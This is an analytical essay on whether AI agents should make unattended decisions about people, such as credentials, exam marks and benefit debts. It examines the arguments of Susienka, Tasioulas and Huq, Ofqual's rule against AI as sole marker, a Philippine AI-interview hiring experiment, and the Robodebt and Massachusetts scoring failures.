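# Barring unattended AI agents from credentialing, assessing or making lasting decisions about people, and why human-review rules are hard to enforce

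## The arguments for reserving these decisions to people, and the replies

Opponents of automated decisions usually argue first that the machine will make mistakes, such as failing a good student or cancelling the wrong licence, and sometimes it will. But error rates justify a ban only while the machine does worse than the people it would replace, so the arguments that deserve most attention are those that might still hold if it did better. These arguments apply most strongly to AI agents, systems that carry out a task over several steps and can update a register or send a letter themselves. When an agent runs unattended, nobody checks each result before it takes effect, so the agent's output is the decision.

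### Four arguments for a ban

The dignity argument holds that a decision about someone's life is an act towards that person as well as a result that may be right or wrong. Christine Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), starts from what the philosopher Stephen Darwall called recognition respect, the respect that people deserve simply for being moral agents. Showing that respect when passing a life sentence requires a judge who understands what the sentence will mean for this one life and takes responsibility for it. Susienka calls this bearing the moral weight. She argues that software cannot do it because it has no self-consciousness and does not share the vulnerability that gives rise to compassion, so a person should decide even where a machine would have reached the same answer. She grants that AI agents pursue goals and respond to their surroundings, but denies that this amounts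 to taking moral responsibility. Her claim is limited to relationships that already carry duties, such as those of doctor and patient, and to "at least some high-stakes cases", which she would leave the public to identify.

*The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, by the legal philosopher John Tasioulas (2024), clarifies how the dignity argument relates to hearing reasons. It opens with Plato's contrast between a doctor who treats slaves, prescribing without listening and hurrying to the next patient, and one who treats free citizens, asking questions, explaining and obtaining consent before doing anything. Tasioulas argues that the rule of law exists chiefly to respect people's capacity to weigh reasons and act on them, and he leaves open whether a decision-maker without that capacity can fully respect it in someone else. The law professor Eugene Volokh considers that question irrelevant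 because only the result matters. He would let software replace judges once its opinions persuade a panel of expert lawyers as well as human opinions do. Tasioulas replies that people often care about process. For example, we have reason to choose our own spouses, even if a benevolent parent would choose better.

Another argument concerns answerability. Whoever exercises power over other people should have to justify it and bear the consequences of getting it wrong. A program can print an explanation, but it cannot resign, pay compensation or be cross-examined, so some person or body has to answer for what it does. In Schmidt Sciences' interview *Community Perspective*, Tasioulas asks whether AI systems that reached better outcomes could also answer for them, and whether they could show the reciprocity possible when one human being judges another. When nobody has to explain or repair a harm,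 there is an accountability gap, as happened in Australia's Robodebt scheme and Michigan's fraud-detection system.

The contestability argument holds that people need a chance to object before a decision takes effect, because records contain errors that often only their subject can spot, and some losses, such as a tenancy or a year of study, cannot be repaired later. Aziz Huq's *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) retells a well-known example from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. An automated background check that gathered data from the web wrongly flagged an Arkansas woman, Catherine Taylor, and she lost federal housing assistance as a result. The mistake came to light only because one conscientious person looked into it. American law has long recognised that the chance to object should come first. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court required a hearing before a state cut off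 welfare payments. A Montreal AI Ethics Institute summary of work on algorithmic recourse adds that people need recourse even when a decision is correct, because they still have to learn what it would take to reverse it.

The last argument is that a faulty system repeats its errors on everyone it judges, so it can harm many more people than one harsh examiner. Susienka objects that biased systems misjudge people at scale and in ways that follow long-standing patterns of injustice. Even Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who favours algorithms for their consistency, accepts, in Tasioulas's paraphrase, that an algorithm may be "noiselessly yet persistently wrong". That consistency also means that a misjudged applicant who asks again will get the same answer.

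In an invented example, 10,000 candidates each have a 2 per cent chance of a wrong result. The expected number of wrong results is 200, whoever does the marking. If many examiners err independently, the standard deviation is the square root of 10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98, which is 14, and a year with 300 wrong results almost never happens. If a single flaw repeats across all the candidates, so that either every result is wrong or none is, the average is still 200 but the standard deviation is 1,400. All 10,000 results are then wrong in one year out of fifty, on average, and none are wrong in the other years. Real systems fall somewhere between these extremes, as do real examiners, who share training and prejudices.

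### Why an error in a credential travels

Credentials are useful because third parties can rely on them without repeating the test. An employer who accepts a degree certificate doesn't examine the applicant again, and so relies on any mistakes behind the certificate too. A background check is not a qualification, but in Taylor's case the people deciding on her housing similarly relied on an error that began in someone else's data. By the time an awarding body corrects its register, an employer may have hired another applicant and a university may have filled its places, and neither has any reason to reconsider.

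A wrong pass also affects other people, such as the patients of an unfit nurse or the customers of an incompetent electrician. Hardly anyone who is wrongly passed complains, so appeals correct only wrong fails. This is a reason, independent of dignity, to check decisions about credentials before awarding them.

### Huq's case for a better machine

Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, rejects a right to a human decision. He points out that people design, train and maintain every automated system, so almost any decision involves humans somewhere. The right therefore has content only if it requires human judgment after the machine has classified the person, and Huq finds no general justification for that requirement.

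Huq argues that accuracy does not justify reserving these decisions to people, because machine-learning tools often make fewer errors where both can perform the task. One of his examples is a study of domestic-violence arraignments, which projected that machine-led decisions could halve repeat offending among released defendants, from 20 to 10 per cent. He thinks dignity may even be a reason to prefer the machine, since an official who ranks people quickly, and who may dislike them, can humiliate a welfare claimant in a way that an impersonal system does not. The reply to the argument that decisions should come with reasons is that public bodies often give none (the US Supreme Court turns away cases without explanation), and that the designers of an algorithm have already built their reasons into it.

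Human inconsistency considerably strengthens the case against reserving these decisions to people. Sunstein, with Daniel Kahneman and Olivier Sibony, uses the word noise for unwanted variation in judgments. One judge's decisions can vary with mood from day to day, and judges can differ from each other because some are harsher in general or towards particular groups. Their worst example comes from the American asylum system, where applications were assigned to judges at random. One judge admitted 5 per cent of applicants and another 88 per cent. Exam markers also disagree about the same script, though less dramatically. Tasioulas objects that discretion is not noise when it tracks real differences between cases. That is true, but because the applications were assigned at random, such differences are unlikely to explain a gap of 83 percentage points. The claim that algorithms are free of noise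 holds only for programs that return the same output for the same input. A language model that samples its answers at random can give the same essay two different marks.

Huq expects that having a person check the machine's output will add errors, and offers two kinds of evidence. In 2005 the Supreme Court turned the federal sentencing guidelines, which Huq treats as a very simple algorithm, from binding rules into advice. Disparities between judges then rose sharply, almost doubling in some jurisdictions, and some studies found wider racial gaps. Studies of probation officers found that when the officers overrode a risk score, they made its predictions worse. The probation studies are the better evidence because they compare predictions with what happened. The sentencing figures show only that judges disagreed, and Huq concedes in a note that disparity alone does not prove an arrangement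 is flawed.

Huq also considers appeals by people whom the machine rightly refused. He calls them "Elizabeth Taylors", to distinguish them from the Catherine Taylors, whom it wronged. Wealth and education may be better predictors than merit of who appeals, and the official who hears the appeals cannot easily tell the two groups apart. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* applies his argument to exams, where flawed reviewers may increase the total number of errors if the parents who contest low grades are mostly wealthy and their children deserved those grades.

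Let *e* be the share of refusals that are wrong. Appeals reduce the number of errors only if *e* × (the share of wrongly refused people who appeal and win) exceeds (1 − *e*) × (the share of rightly refused people who appeal and win). In an invented example, 200 of 10,000 refusals are wrong. Half of the wrongly refused people appeal and 80 per cent of those win, which corrects 80 errors. A tenth of the rightly refused people appeal and a tenth of those win, which creates 98 new errors. The condition is harder to meet when *e* is smaller, so appeals are more likely to add errors than remove them when the machine is more accurate. This comparison counts wrongful refusals and wrongful grants equally. If a wrongful refusal is 1.5 times as bad as a wrongful grant, the appeals in the example do more good than harm. For a surgeon's licence, however, a wrongful grant may well be worse.

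Huq proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision in place of a human one. By "well-calibrated" he means that the tool does not rely on flawed training data, meets common standards of industry performance and, once lawyers have worked out the details, complies with due process, privacy and equality norms. This is looser than the statistical sense, in which a risk score is calibrated if, for example, 30 per cent of the people scored at 30 per cent go on to do the thing predicted. Taylor's remedy would be an audit that repairs the system for everyone. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* later reframed the idea as a right to better decisions, from people or machines. Huq calls his own version tentative and sets limits on it that his admirers sometimes leave out. He thinks machines are unsuited to decisions with an ethical component and to questions whose answers cannot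 be soundly measured.

Solove and Matsumi (2024) object to comparing flawed people with machines. They argue that automated decisions rely on quantifiable data and leave out the rest, which changes the nature of the decision. This objection is strong against a scoring tool with fixed inputs but weaker against a system that can hold a conversation.

### The interview experiment

The economists Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel (2025) tested such a system on real job applicants in *Voice AI in Firms*, working with PSG Global Solutions, which recruits for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. Between 7 March and 7 June 2025 the company received 70,884 applications, of which 67,056 were eligible. The experiment randomly assigned 40,103 of these to an interview with an AI voice agent, 13,557 to one with a human recruiter, and 13,396 to a choice between the two. The agent followed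 the recruiters' interview guide, could ask follow-up questions, and disclosed at the start that it was an AI. Applicants then sat a standardised test of language and analytical skills.

In every arm a human recruiter reviewed the interview and the test scores and made the hiring decision. The agent told applicants so.

| Outcome, as a share of all applicants assigned | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
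|---|---|---|
| Received a job offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| Still employed after one month | 4.62% | 5.42% |

With AI interviews, job offers rose by 12 per cent, job starts by 18 per cent and one-month retention by 17 per cent, all in relative terms. Of the company's recruiters who were surveyed, 48 per cent had forecast lower retention after AI interviews and only 13 per cent had forecast higher. Of the applicants who had a choice, 78 per cent chose the AI. In a survey of applicants, 3.30 per cent reported gender discrimination after AI interviews, against 5.98 per cent after human interviews, although only 14 per cent of those invited completed the survey. A later version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026), in *Voice AI in Firms*, adds that the productivity of the people hired did not fall.

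The most likely explanation is that the agent collected better information. Its interviews covered a median of nine topics, compared with five in the recruiters' interviews. But 5 per cent of applicants ended the interview because they did not want to talk to an AI, and 7 per cent of the interviews had technical problems. According to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*, recruiters took about twice as long to review the AI's interviews as their own.

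Recruiters scored the interviews they had conducted, whereas a recruiter who had not taken part scored the AI's interviews, knowing that a machine had asked the questions. Some of the rise in offers may come from this difference. Recruiters scored the AI's interviews more generously, and they also gave the language test more weight when deciding on those applicants. The later gains in starts and retention suggest that generosity does not fully explain the rise. The result may not apply far beyond its setting, since, as *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) notes, it comes from one provider, one labour market and one family of jobs. In Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, Jabarian similarly says that voice AI probably suits high-volume, structured roles best.

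The experiment undermines the premise that only people can draw out what an applicant has to say, and it shows what might be lost under a rule against any use of AI in assessment. It does not test decisions made by a machine. It also does not measure wrongful refusals, because about nine in ten applicants in each arm received no offer and the retention figures do not cover them.

### A ban, a review and an appeal

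Writers on both sides switch between three remedies without saying so. Under a ban, a person makes the decision and the machine may only supply material for it. Under prior review, often called a human in the loop, the machine proposes a result that takes effect only if a person approves it. With an appeal, the machine's decision takes effect at once and the affected person may ask someone to reconsider it.

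European law makes it easy to confuse a ban on automated decisions with a right to appeal them. *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*, from Tech Policy Press, describes how the General Data Protection Regulation combines a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision, which reads like a ban, with a right to obtain human intervention, which reads like an appeal. Alvarez-Pallete, Calderón and colleagues (2026), in *Personal Data as a Human Right*, put "limits to automation and meaningful human control" under a single heading, though the first would exclude the machine and the second would allow it under supervision. Susienka even lists Huq among the advocates of a right to a human decision. The distinction also matters for weighing evidence, because Huq's point about who appeals is an argument against appeals but not against a ban. Under a ban, a person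 hears every case and nobody has to come forward.

Prior review, which legislators like as a seemingly sensible middle course, works only if the reviewer actually exercises judgment. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of over a hundred studies in which adding a person lowered performance, on average, when the AI alone decided better than the person alone. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) warns that a review requirement can also let an agency adopt a flawed algorithm and escape blame for the harm.

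### If the machine is more accurate

For some credentials, it is hard even to say what it would mean for a machine to err less often than the people it would replace. Anyone can check later whether a released defendant reoffended, but an essay's grade can only be checked against the opinions of other examiners. Essay marking is therefore a doubtful candidate for automation under Huq's own test, which requires a sound measure of the answer. The remaining question is which arguments for reserving these decisions to people would still hold if the machine did make fewer errors.

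The risk that a machine will repeat the same error across many candidates does not justify a ban. If the machine makes fewer mistakes overall and within each group of candidates, returning the work to people would spread the errors out but wrong more candidates. The remaining worry is that the system may fail later, because a low average error rate on past candidates does not rule out a faulty update or trouble with an unfamiliar kind of exam script. A central flaw can also affect everyone before anybody notices. These risks support auditing the system, re-marking samples by hand and giving somebody the power to stop it. Huq has the stronger argument here, and he can add that a central flaw, once found, can be repaired centrally.

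The argument from contestability holds in part. A machine that is right about 98 people in 100 still wrongs the other two, and its overall accuracy does not help Catherine Taylor. But appeals correct some kinds of error more reliably than others. If the record confuses one person with another, a document settles the matter and an undeserving appellant rarely wins, so the appeal removes more errors than it creates. If the complaint is that an essay deserved a higher mark, the reviewer can offer only a second opinion, and Huq's worry applies in full. The argument therefore supports notice, a pause before the decision takes effect, and a person with authority to correct the record, but not a ban. For credentials, the pause matters more than the appeal, because no later correction reaches everyone who has already relied on the mistake.

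A low error rate does not ensure that anyone can explain the remaining errors or compensate for them. But someone can be answerable for decisions without a person taking part in each one. A drug company is answerable for a bad batch even though nobody examined every tablet. The argument therefore supports having a named body with the duty to explain errors and the power to repair them, whichever remedy a legislature chooses. Requiring a person to review decisions beforehand can even undermine answerability. Susienka quotes the legal scholar Karen Yeung on "moral crumple zones", people whose main function in an automated process is to take the blame for a system they only partly control.

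Of the four arguments, only Susienka's argument from dignity still supports a ban if the machine decides better than a person, as Susienka intended. Anyone who shares Volokh's view that only results matter will reject its first premise. Even for those who accept it, the argument applies better to some of these decisions than to others. It fits a hearing at which a doctor may lose a licence, or a meeting at which a manager dismisses someone after twenty years' service, but it fits written examinations badly. Susienka wants the decision-maker to see the particular person, whereas exam boards commonly try to make marking fair by hiding candidates' names so that the marker doesn't.

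The dignity argument does not strictly exclude machine advice either. Susienka asks that a human agent endorse the judgment in each person's case, knowing what it means for that person's life. Someone who had read the file and was ready to disagree with a machine's recommendation could do that. A clerk who hurriedly approves a screenful of results could not, though the two approvals look the same from the outside.

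## Exam marking in England: a rule against AI as the sole marker

In 2020, England issued school grades calculated with ordinary statistics, and abandoned the method within a week. At the time, nobody was proposing that language models should mark essays.

### The 2020 grading algorithm

In March 2020 the government cancelled that summer's GCSEs, which pupils take at about 16, and A levels, which they take at about 18 and which universities base their offers on. Ofqual, England's independent qualifications regulator, had to arrange grades with no scripts to mark. It asked every school for the grade each pupil would probably have achieved in each subject, and for a ranking of the pupils within each grade. Using the teachers' estimates unchanged would have raised the share of A-level entries graded A or A* from about 25 per cent to about 38 per cent, so for most classes Ofqual used only the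 ranking.

Ofqual's interim report, published with the results, set out the calculation. For A levels it began with the grades that a school's pupils had achieved in the subject from 2017 to 2019. It then looked at the GCSE results of those earlier pupils and of the 2020 class, and used the national relationship between GCSEs and A levels to predict how each group would do. If the 2020 class had the stronger GCSEs, the school's expected share of high grades went up. In symbols, the share of the class to receive a given grade was

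P = c + r(p − q)

where *c* is the share of past pupils who achieved the grade, *p* the share predicted for the 2020 class, *q* the share predicted for the past pupils, and *r* the proportion of pupils whose earlier results Ofqual could match. Suppose that 20 per cent of a school's past pupils got an A or A*, that their GCSEs would have predicted 22 per cent, and that the 2020 class's GCSEs predict 27. With complete records, P is 25 per cent. In a class of 20, the five pupils at the top of the teachers' ranking get an A or A*. A final adjustment kept the national results close to those of earlier years.

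A pupil's own GCSE results affected only how many of each grade the class received. An outstanding pupil at a school with poor past results could rank first and still miss the top grade, because the class received hardly any top grades.

The method was unreliable for small classes, where three years of results might amount to a dozen grades. If a school had about five entries or fewer in a subject, Ofqual used the teachers' estimates. For between about five and fifteen entries, it combined the estimates with the calculation, giving the estimates more weight in smaller classes. Teachers' estimates were generous, so pupils in small classes benefited more from them, and independent schools have more small classes. The share of A and A* grades rose by 4.7 percentage points at independent schools and by 2 points at comprehensives.

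When the A-level results came out on 13 August, about 39 per cent of grades were lower than the teachers' estimates, and 3.5 per cent were lower by two grades or more. Pupils protested in the streets. On 17 August Ofqual and the government withdrew the calculated grades, and each pupil received the teachers' estimate, or the calculated grade where that was higher.

People took part at every stage, with teachers supplying the rankings and statisticians choosing the formula, but nobody looked at an individual pupil's result and decided that it was right. Pupils could not argue that an answer deserved more marks, because there were no answers to mark. In *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper that Ofqual published in January 2026, Joanna Williamson cites the episode as evidence that people react strongly when the assumed terms of an exam change. She considers it legitimate for students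 to expect experts who understand their work to mark it, however accurate the alternative.

### What the rule forbids

In September 2023 Ofqual wrote to all awarding organisations (the exam boards and other bodies that issue qualifications) to tell them that using AI as the sole marker of students' work breaks its regulations. It repeated the rule in a policy paper in April 2024. The rule covers a large system. Ofqual's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026) counts 248 awarding organisations and 11.8 million certificates in a year.

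Ofqual derived the ban from existing conditions, which its *Online standardisation of assessors* (2020) quotes. Condition H1.1 requires an awarding organisation to ensure, as far as possible, that the marking criteria are "understood by Assessors and accurately applied", and applied consistently regardless of the assessor or student. Condition J1.8 defines an assessor as "a person who undertakes marking or the review of marking", using criteria to judge what a student has attained. For GCSEs, condition GCSE10 in Ofqual's *GCSE 9 to 1 qualification level conditions and requirements* adds that assessors must do all marking not done by schools. Since a program is not a person, it cannot be an assessor. Gateway Qualifications, an awarding organisation, draws the same conclusion in *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work*, and applies it to work marked by schools and colleges too.

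Ofqual (2024) gives two reasons for the rule. First, its regulations require human judgement in marking decisions. Second, bias, inaccuracy and a lack of transparency could make marking unfair, and Ofqual wants more evidence before it relies on AI in so important a process. Better AI could eventually resolve the second concern, but it could not meet the first requirement unless Ofqual changed its regulations, or at least its view of what counts as judgement. Williamson defines academic judgement as a cognitive activity about someone else's cognition, and holds that no current AI system exercises it. On that definition, a machine could match the chief examiner's marks perfectly without exercising judgement.

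Following a government white paper, Ofqual uses the term AI only for systems that are adaptive and autonomous. The ban therefore does not cover a program that applies a marking scheme fixed by human experts, such as an answer key for multiple-choice questions. This is sensible because all the expert judgement in a multiple-choice paper goes into writing the questions and the key, whereas most of the judgement needed to assess a history essay is exercised during marking.

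### The room left for AI

Ofqual permits AI to complement human marking and to check its quality. Williamson examines several arrangements between those uses and a fully automatic marker. The table gives the main difficulty she finds with each, and whether an examiner would read every answer.

| Arrangement | Does a person read every answer? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| AI marks, a person checks a sample | No | One unexplained error may mean re-marking everything |
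| AI marks, a person reviews every answer | In form, yes | No saving, and the reviewer may simply follow the machine |
| AI and a person mark separately, and large differences go to review | Yes | The reviewer must weigh two marks produced in different ways |
| AI marks most answers, a person marks those it flags | No | Students are in effect judged by slightly different criteria |
| AI marks some skills, a person marks the others | Probably | The two marks may credit the same merit twice |

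Which of these the rule allows depends on the meaning of "sole". Ofqual's policy forbids AI as a sole marker, but Williamson writes at one point that AI as "a sole or primary marker" would break the regulations. She also describes the banned use as AI being the only mechanism that determines a student's mark. Read that way, the rule applies to each student separately, so checking only a sample would break it, because AI alone would have marked the students outside the sample. Having a person review every answer would formally comply. But Williamson cites a legal argument that a machine remains the decision-maker if the person approves its decision without scrutiny, and she leaves open how much human involvement is enough.

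Little has changed since. Ofqual's chief regulator, Sir Ian Bauckham, gave evidence to MPs on 13 January 2026 (House of Commons Education Committee, *The Work of the Office of Qualifications and Examinations Regulation*, 2026). He told them that AI "still makes mistakes" and was unsuitable as the primary marker of exam papers, though useful for checking question papers before anyone sits them (Heart, *'Cause for anxiety' over AI being used by students to cheat*). Ofqual's view in Tes, a magazine for teachers, was that AI showed promise for quality assurance and for training markers but was "nowhere near ready to take over high-stakes marking". Ofqual's *Regulatory efficiency report 2026* (2026) records that it also asked awarding organisations whether its rules were holding back innovative uses of AI.

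Ofqual then revised its policy on 16 July 2026 to put more emphasis on efficiency and economic growth, but kept the rule. Ofqual said in its notice, reposted in BATOD's *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*, a bulletin for teachers of the deaf, that "our regulatory approach remains the same". England is stricter here than the European Union, which classes AI that evaluates learning outcomes as high-risk but does not forbid it.

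Ofqual's separate consultation on exams taken on a computer, *Regulating on-screen assessment* (2025), which ran until 5 March 2026, may matter more in the long run. Most candidates still write by hand, so a machine must transcribe an answer before marking it, and Williamson points out that language models used for transcription may silently correct a student's mistakes. On-screen exams would remove that obstacle. According to nasen, a special-needs education charity, the consultation proposed starting slowly. Each of the four boards that offer GCSEs and A levels could introduce up to two on-screen qualifications, none of them in a subject with more than 100,000 entries.

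### How anyone would know that an examiner had judged

An awarding organisation has to train its examiners before they mark, and the training produces a lot of evidence about them. Senior examiners first agree a definitive mark and a written rationale for each of a set of real answers. New examiners practise on some of these answers and see where their marks differ from the definitive ones. They then mark a test set, and can start live marking only if their marks match the definitive ones or fall within an agreed tolerance. Ofqual repeatedly warns in its guidance on standardisation that an examiner can give the right mark for the wrong reasons. It therefore recommends that the software show where on the page the examiner found each creditworthy point, beside the places where the senior examiner found them, and that a team leader also discuss the marking with the examiner.

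Once live marking starts, boards rely largely on seed items. Ofqual's *Marking consistency metrics* (2016) describes how these work. Senior examiners mark some answers in advance, and the system adds them to each examiner's allocation, where they typically make up about 5 per cent of the answers. The examiner cannot tell which answers are seeds and does not see the agreed mark. Only one examiner marks most of the other answers, because double marking everything would cost too much and take too long.

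Condition GCSE10 requires the board to monitor whether examiners understand the criteria and apply them accurately and consistently, and to correct the effects when an examiner does not. It does not require a written reason for each mark. If a student or school asks for a review of marking, condition GCSE17 requires the reviewing assessor to decide whether there was a marking error, correct any error, and document the reasons. If there was no error, the mark must stand, even if the reviewer would have been slightly more generous. This partly addresses Huq's worry about appeals that offer only a second opinion.

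All these checks predate AI marking, and they test whether the mark is right. In an invented example, a board shows its examiners a machine's suggested marks, and one examiner accepts them all without reading the answers. That examiner has 300 answers, including 15 seeds, and the machine's mark is outside the tolerance 4 per cent of the time. The examiner fails 0.6 seeds on average and has a 54 per cent chance of passing all 15. A conscientious colleague whose marks are outside the tolerance 6 per cent of the time fails 0.9 on average, and so looks slightly worse under this monitoring than the examiner who read nothing.

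Other evidence could expose that examiner, such as very short reading times or a record of agreeing with the machine even when it marked an answer wrongly. A board could test for this deliberately by attaching false suggestions to some of its seeds. Asking examiners to annotate the script helps less than it used to, because a machine can supply plausible annotations too.

The most promising arrangement is the third in the table, in which the examiner marks first and never sees the machine's mark. Agreement between the two marks is then informative, because the examiner had nothing to copy. This also avoids anchoring, where seeing an existing mark influences the person checking it. Williamson lists this advantage, and notes that people may check work less well than they would have done it themselves, especially when most of what they check is correct. However, the board still has to pay for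 a full human marking, and no arrangement stops an examiner who works at home from showing a candidate's answer to a chatbot on another screen.

Marking done by schools is even harder to supervise. Ofqual's *Awarding organisation controls for centre assessments* expects boards to scrutinise schools' marking each year, with some visits in person and some at short notice. But apart from moderation, in which the board checks and may adjust a school's marks, this scrutiny can take place after final results are issued. A board might therefore not discover that a teacher had let a chatbot mark coursework until students had their certificates. Ofqual's *Qualifications that work for learners and accountability when they don’t* (2025) announced a revised enforcement policy to help it act decisively when awarding organisations fall short. This is of limited use if the chatbot gives the same marks a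 teacher would have given, because the marks won't reveal the breach.

### The objection from human inconsistency

*The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update*, a statement from the industry's professional body, the e-Assessment Association, argues against too much caution. Human markers get tired, shift their standards and disagree, which is why double marking and moderation exist. The association says AI should be judged on whether it can make the whole process more accurate and fair. It cites a project in which AI marks agreed with moderated benchmark marks more than 91 per cent of the time over tens of thousands of answers, with doubtful cases sent to people.

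Ofqual's research supports the premise. The 2018 update to *Marking consistency metrics* estimated the probability that a candidate receives the definitive grade, which is the grade they would get if senior examiners' marks were used throughout. For a whole qualification, it ranged from 0.96 in mathematics to 0.52 in English language and literature. The 2016 study showed a similar pattern for single papers. Tes' *Markers disagree with ‘correct’ grades on half of English literature exam papers* gives averages of about 95 per cent for French, 85 per cent for physics and just over 50 per cent for English literature.

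These numbers sound worse than they are, because an essay may have several legitimate marks and the metric counts only one of them as correct. Tes reported Ofqual's reply that the probability of receiving a grade within one of the definitive grade was above 0.95 in every qualification studied. The magazine observed that this is little comfort to a student whose college place depends on getting a 4 in English instead of a 3.

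The design of the exam also affects how consistent grades are, as Dickens mentions in *Half of English Literature exam papers not given ‘correct’ grade, Ofqual finds*. If candidates' total marks are normally distributed around the definitive total with a standard deviation of 4 marks, and candidates are spread evenly across grades that each span 8 marks, about 61 per cent get the definitive grade. If each grade spans 16 marks, about 80 per cent do, though the marking is no better. Part of the inconsistency therefore comes from dividing imprecise marks into narrow grades, and an AI's marks would be divided into the same grades.

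The association's 91 per cent is not comparable with Ofqual's 52 per cent, because the first measures agreement on marks for individual answers and the second measures the chance of a grade for a whole qualification. Agreement also depends heavily on how hard the questions are. Agreement with human marks is weak evidence on its own, because a machine can match them by rewarding features that merely accompany good answers, such as length. Williamson cites test developers' guidance that further evidence is needed of what the marks measure. She also reports experiments in which some language-model scoring engines gave undeserved credit to shuffled words and fluent nonsense, a weakness that students would exploit if they learned of it.

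Another difficulty is peculiar to England. Exam boards there write new questions for each session and almost never try them out beforehand, so there are no marked answers to train a machine on for a particular question. General-purpose language models could solve this by working from the mark scheme alone, but the randomness in their marks is hard to remove. In one experiment that Williamson cites, turning down the randomness setting sometimes made the marks vary more. Much of the evidence in her paper concerns models such as GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which better models have since replaced, so its findings about accuracy now deserve less weight than its points about evidence and responsibility.

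Her account of fairness is more convincing. Drawing on the assessment researcher Paul Newton, she notes that parents and students tolerate random error more readily than bias because random error favours no one. This explains why the public might prefer inconsistent human markers to a machine that repeats its errors, but it doesn't show that the preference is wise, since a student can lose a college place to random error too.

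Some philosophers see a double standard in objections to AI's opacity, since nobody can see inside an examiner's head either. Williamson, drawing on Jocelyn Maclure, replies that AI should be compared with the institution around the examiner, including the training, seeding and review described above, which are all designed to contain the failings of individuals. This is a good argument against using AI without such safeguards, but a weaker one against the e-Assessment Association's proposal to use AI within them. The evidence so far makes a strong case for AI as a second marker in subjects such as English, but its use as the only marker remains unproved because trials on England's own papers are lacking.

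### Massachusetts, 2025

Massachusetts allowed software to be the sole marker of an essay, which Ofqual forbids. In the state's 2025 tests, people gave a second reading to about 10 per cent of the essays that software had scored. About 1,400 essays, out of roughly 750,000, received wrong scores. NBC10 Boston reported that a teacher in Lowell discovered the error when preliminary results arrived over the summer and she read her pupils' essays and found scores that did not fit the writing. The district told the state education department, and the testing contractor, Cognia, rescored the affected essays. The department blamed a temporary technical problem.

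Fewer than one essay in 500 was affected, which would be a good error rate for human markers, so the episode is poor evidence that machines mark worse than people. It is better evidence of the limits of sampling. If the second readings were a random tenth, they would have included about 140 of the faulty essays, yet the alarm was raised in a classroom. A second reading protects the essay that gets one, but it protects the others only if somebody notices a pattern in the disagreements and traces the cause. Such a pattern is easy to miss when 140 bad scores are spread among some 75,000 second readings, because honest readers often differ by a point.

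The Lowell teacher could compare the essays with their scores, and she knew what her pupils could do. English exam boards must also make marked scripts available, but they may charge a fee and require requests to go through the school. An error that affected a few pupils in each of many schools would be discovered only if enough of them suspected a mistake and asked for their scripts.

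## Robodebt and Michigan's fraud system: decisions that accumulated without review

A teacher noticed the wrong essay scores in Massachusetts over a single summer, but two government systems that demanded money from benefit claimants went wrong for much longer. Australia's Robodebt scheme ran for more than four years, and Michigan's MiDAS issued automatic findings of fraud for almost two years. Both applied simple fixed rules, and anyone with the right payslips could have checked the arithmetic.

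### How Robodebt produced a debt

Australia pays unemployment benefit by the fortnight, and the amount depends on what the recipient earned in that fortnight. But the tax office's pay records often cover a whole year. From about July 2015 to November 2019, the Department of Human Services, which ran the benefits agency Centrelink, used those records to look for people who had declared too little income. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) describes the procedure.

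The department's computer spread a person's recorded income evenly over the period, which for a full year meant 26 equal fortnights. It then compared the result with the income the person had declared to Centrelink. If the two differed, the department asked the person to explain why. If the person did not supply enough information, the department deemed them to owe a debt based on the averaged figures. It collected the money by reducing later benefits, taking tax refunds or recovering it from bank accounts.

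Suppose someone earns A$26,000 in the first half of a year, at A$2,000 a fortnight, then loses the job and claims benefit for the second half, correctly declaring no income. Averaging that income over the year gives A$1,000 for every fortnight, including the 13 on benefit. The benefit in this example is an invented one of A$550 a fortnight, which falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100. The person was entitled to the full A$550 and owes nothing. But on an income of A$1,000 the payment would have been only A$100, so the computer calculates an overpayment of A$450 a fortnight, or A$5,850 in all.

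Averaging income works for someone who earned the same amount every fortnight, but not for people who move in and out of work, who are largely the people unemployment benefit exists for. It also reversed the burden of proof. The recipient had to disprove an estimate, perhaps with payslips from a job that had ended years before, without the department having to show what they had earned in a given fortnight.

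Before automation, staff reviewed about 20,000 files a year by hand, according to the Royal Commission report reproduced in Barnold Law's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). *Ombudsman slams Centrelink debt system* (Bushell-Embling, 2017) reported that the department sent about 20,000 notices a week after automation. That is roughly fifty times the earlier rate, though a notice is not quite equivalent to a reviewed file. Bushell-Embling also gives a reported error rate of 20 per cent, or about 4,000 wrong notices a week. That figure predates the Commonwealth's admission that it had no proper legal basis for any debt based on averaging alone.

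Under the scheme, the Commonwealth unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, an average of about A$4,070 each. It collected about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them. The government had expected the budget package containing the scheme to save A$1.7 billion over five years. Instead, according to The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026), the scheme has cost it more than A$2.4 billion. Some recipients went without food, and the Federal Court refers to many documented deaths connected with the debts.

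### What officials knew

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, investigated how this had happened. The Federal Court's judgment quotes its findings at length. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, pointed out that the law required the use of actual fortnightly income and that averaging might not comply. In February 2015, officials sent ministers a minute recording the department's view that the law would have to change. Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services and later prime minister, signed it on 20 February.

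By 3 March the proposal drafted for Cabinet said that no legislation was needed. It left out the word "averaging" and falsely claimed that the method of assessing income would not change. The Commission found that Morrison knew the scheme still relied on averaging and had a duty to ask why the legal position had apparently reversed. It found that he "chose not to inquire" and so allowed Cabinet to be misled.

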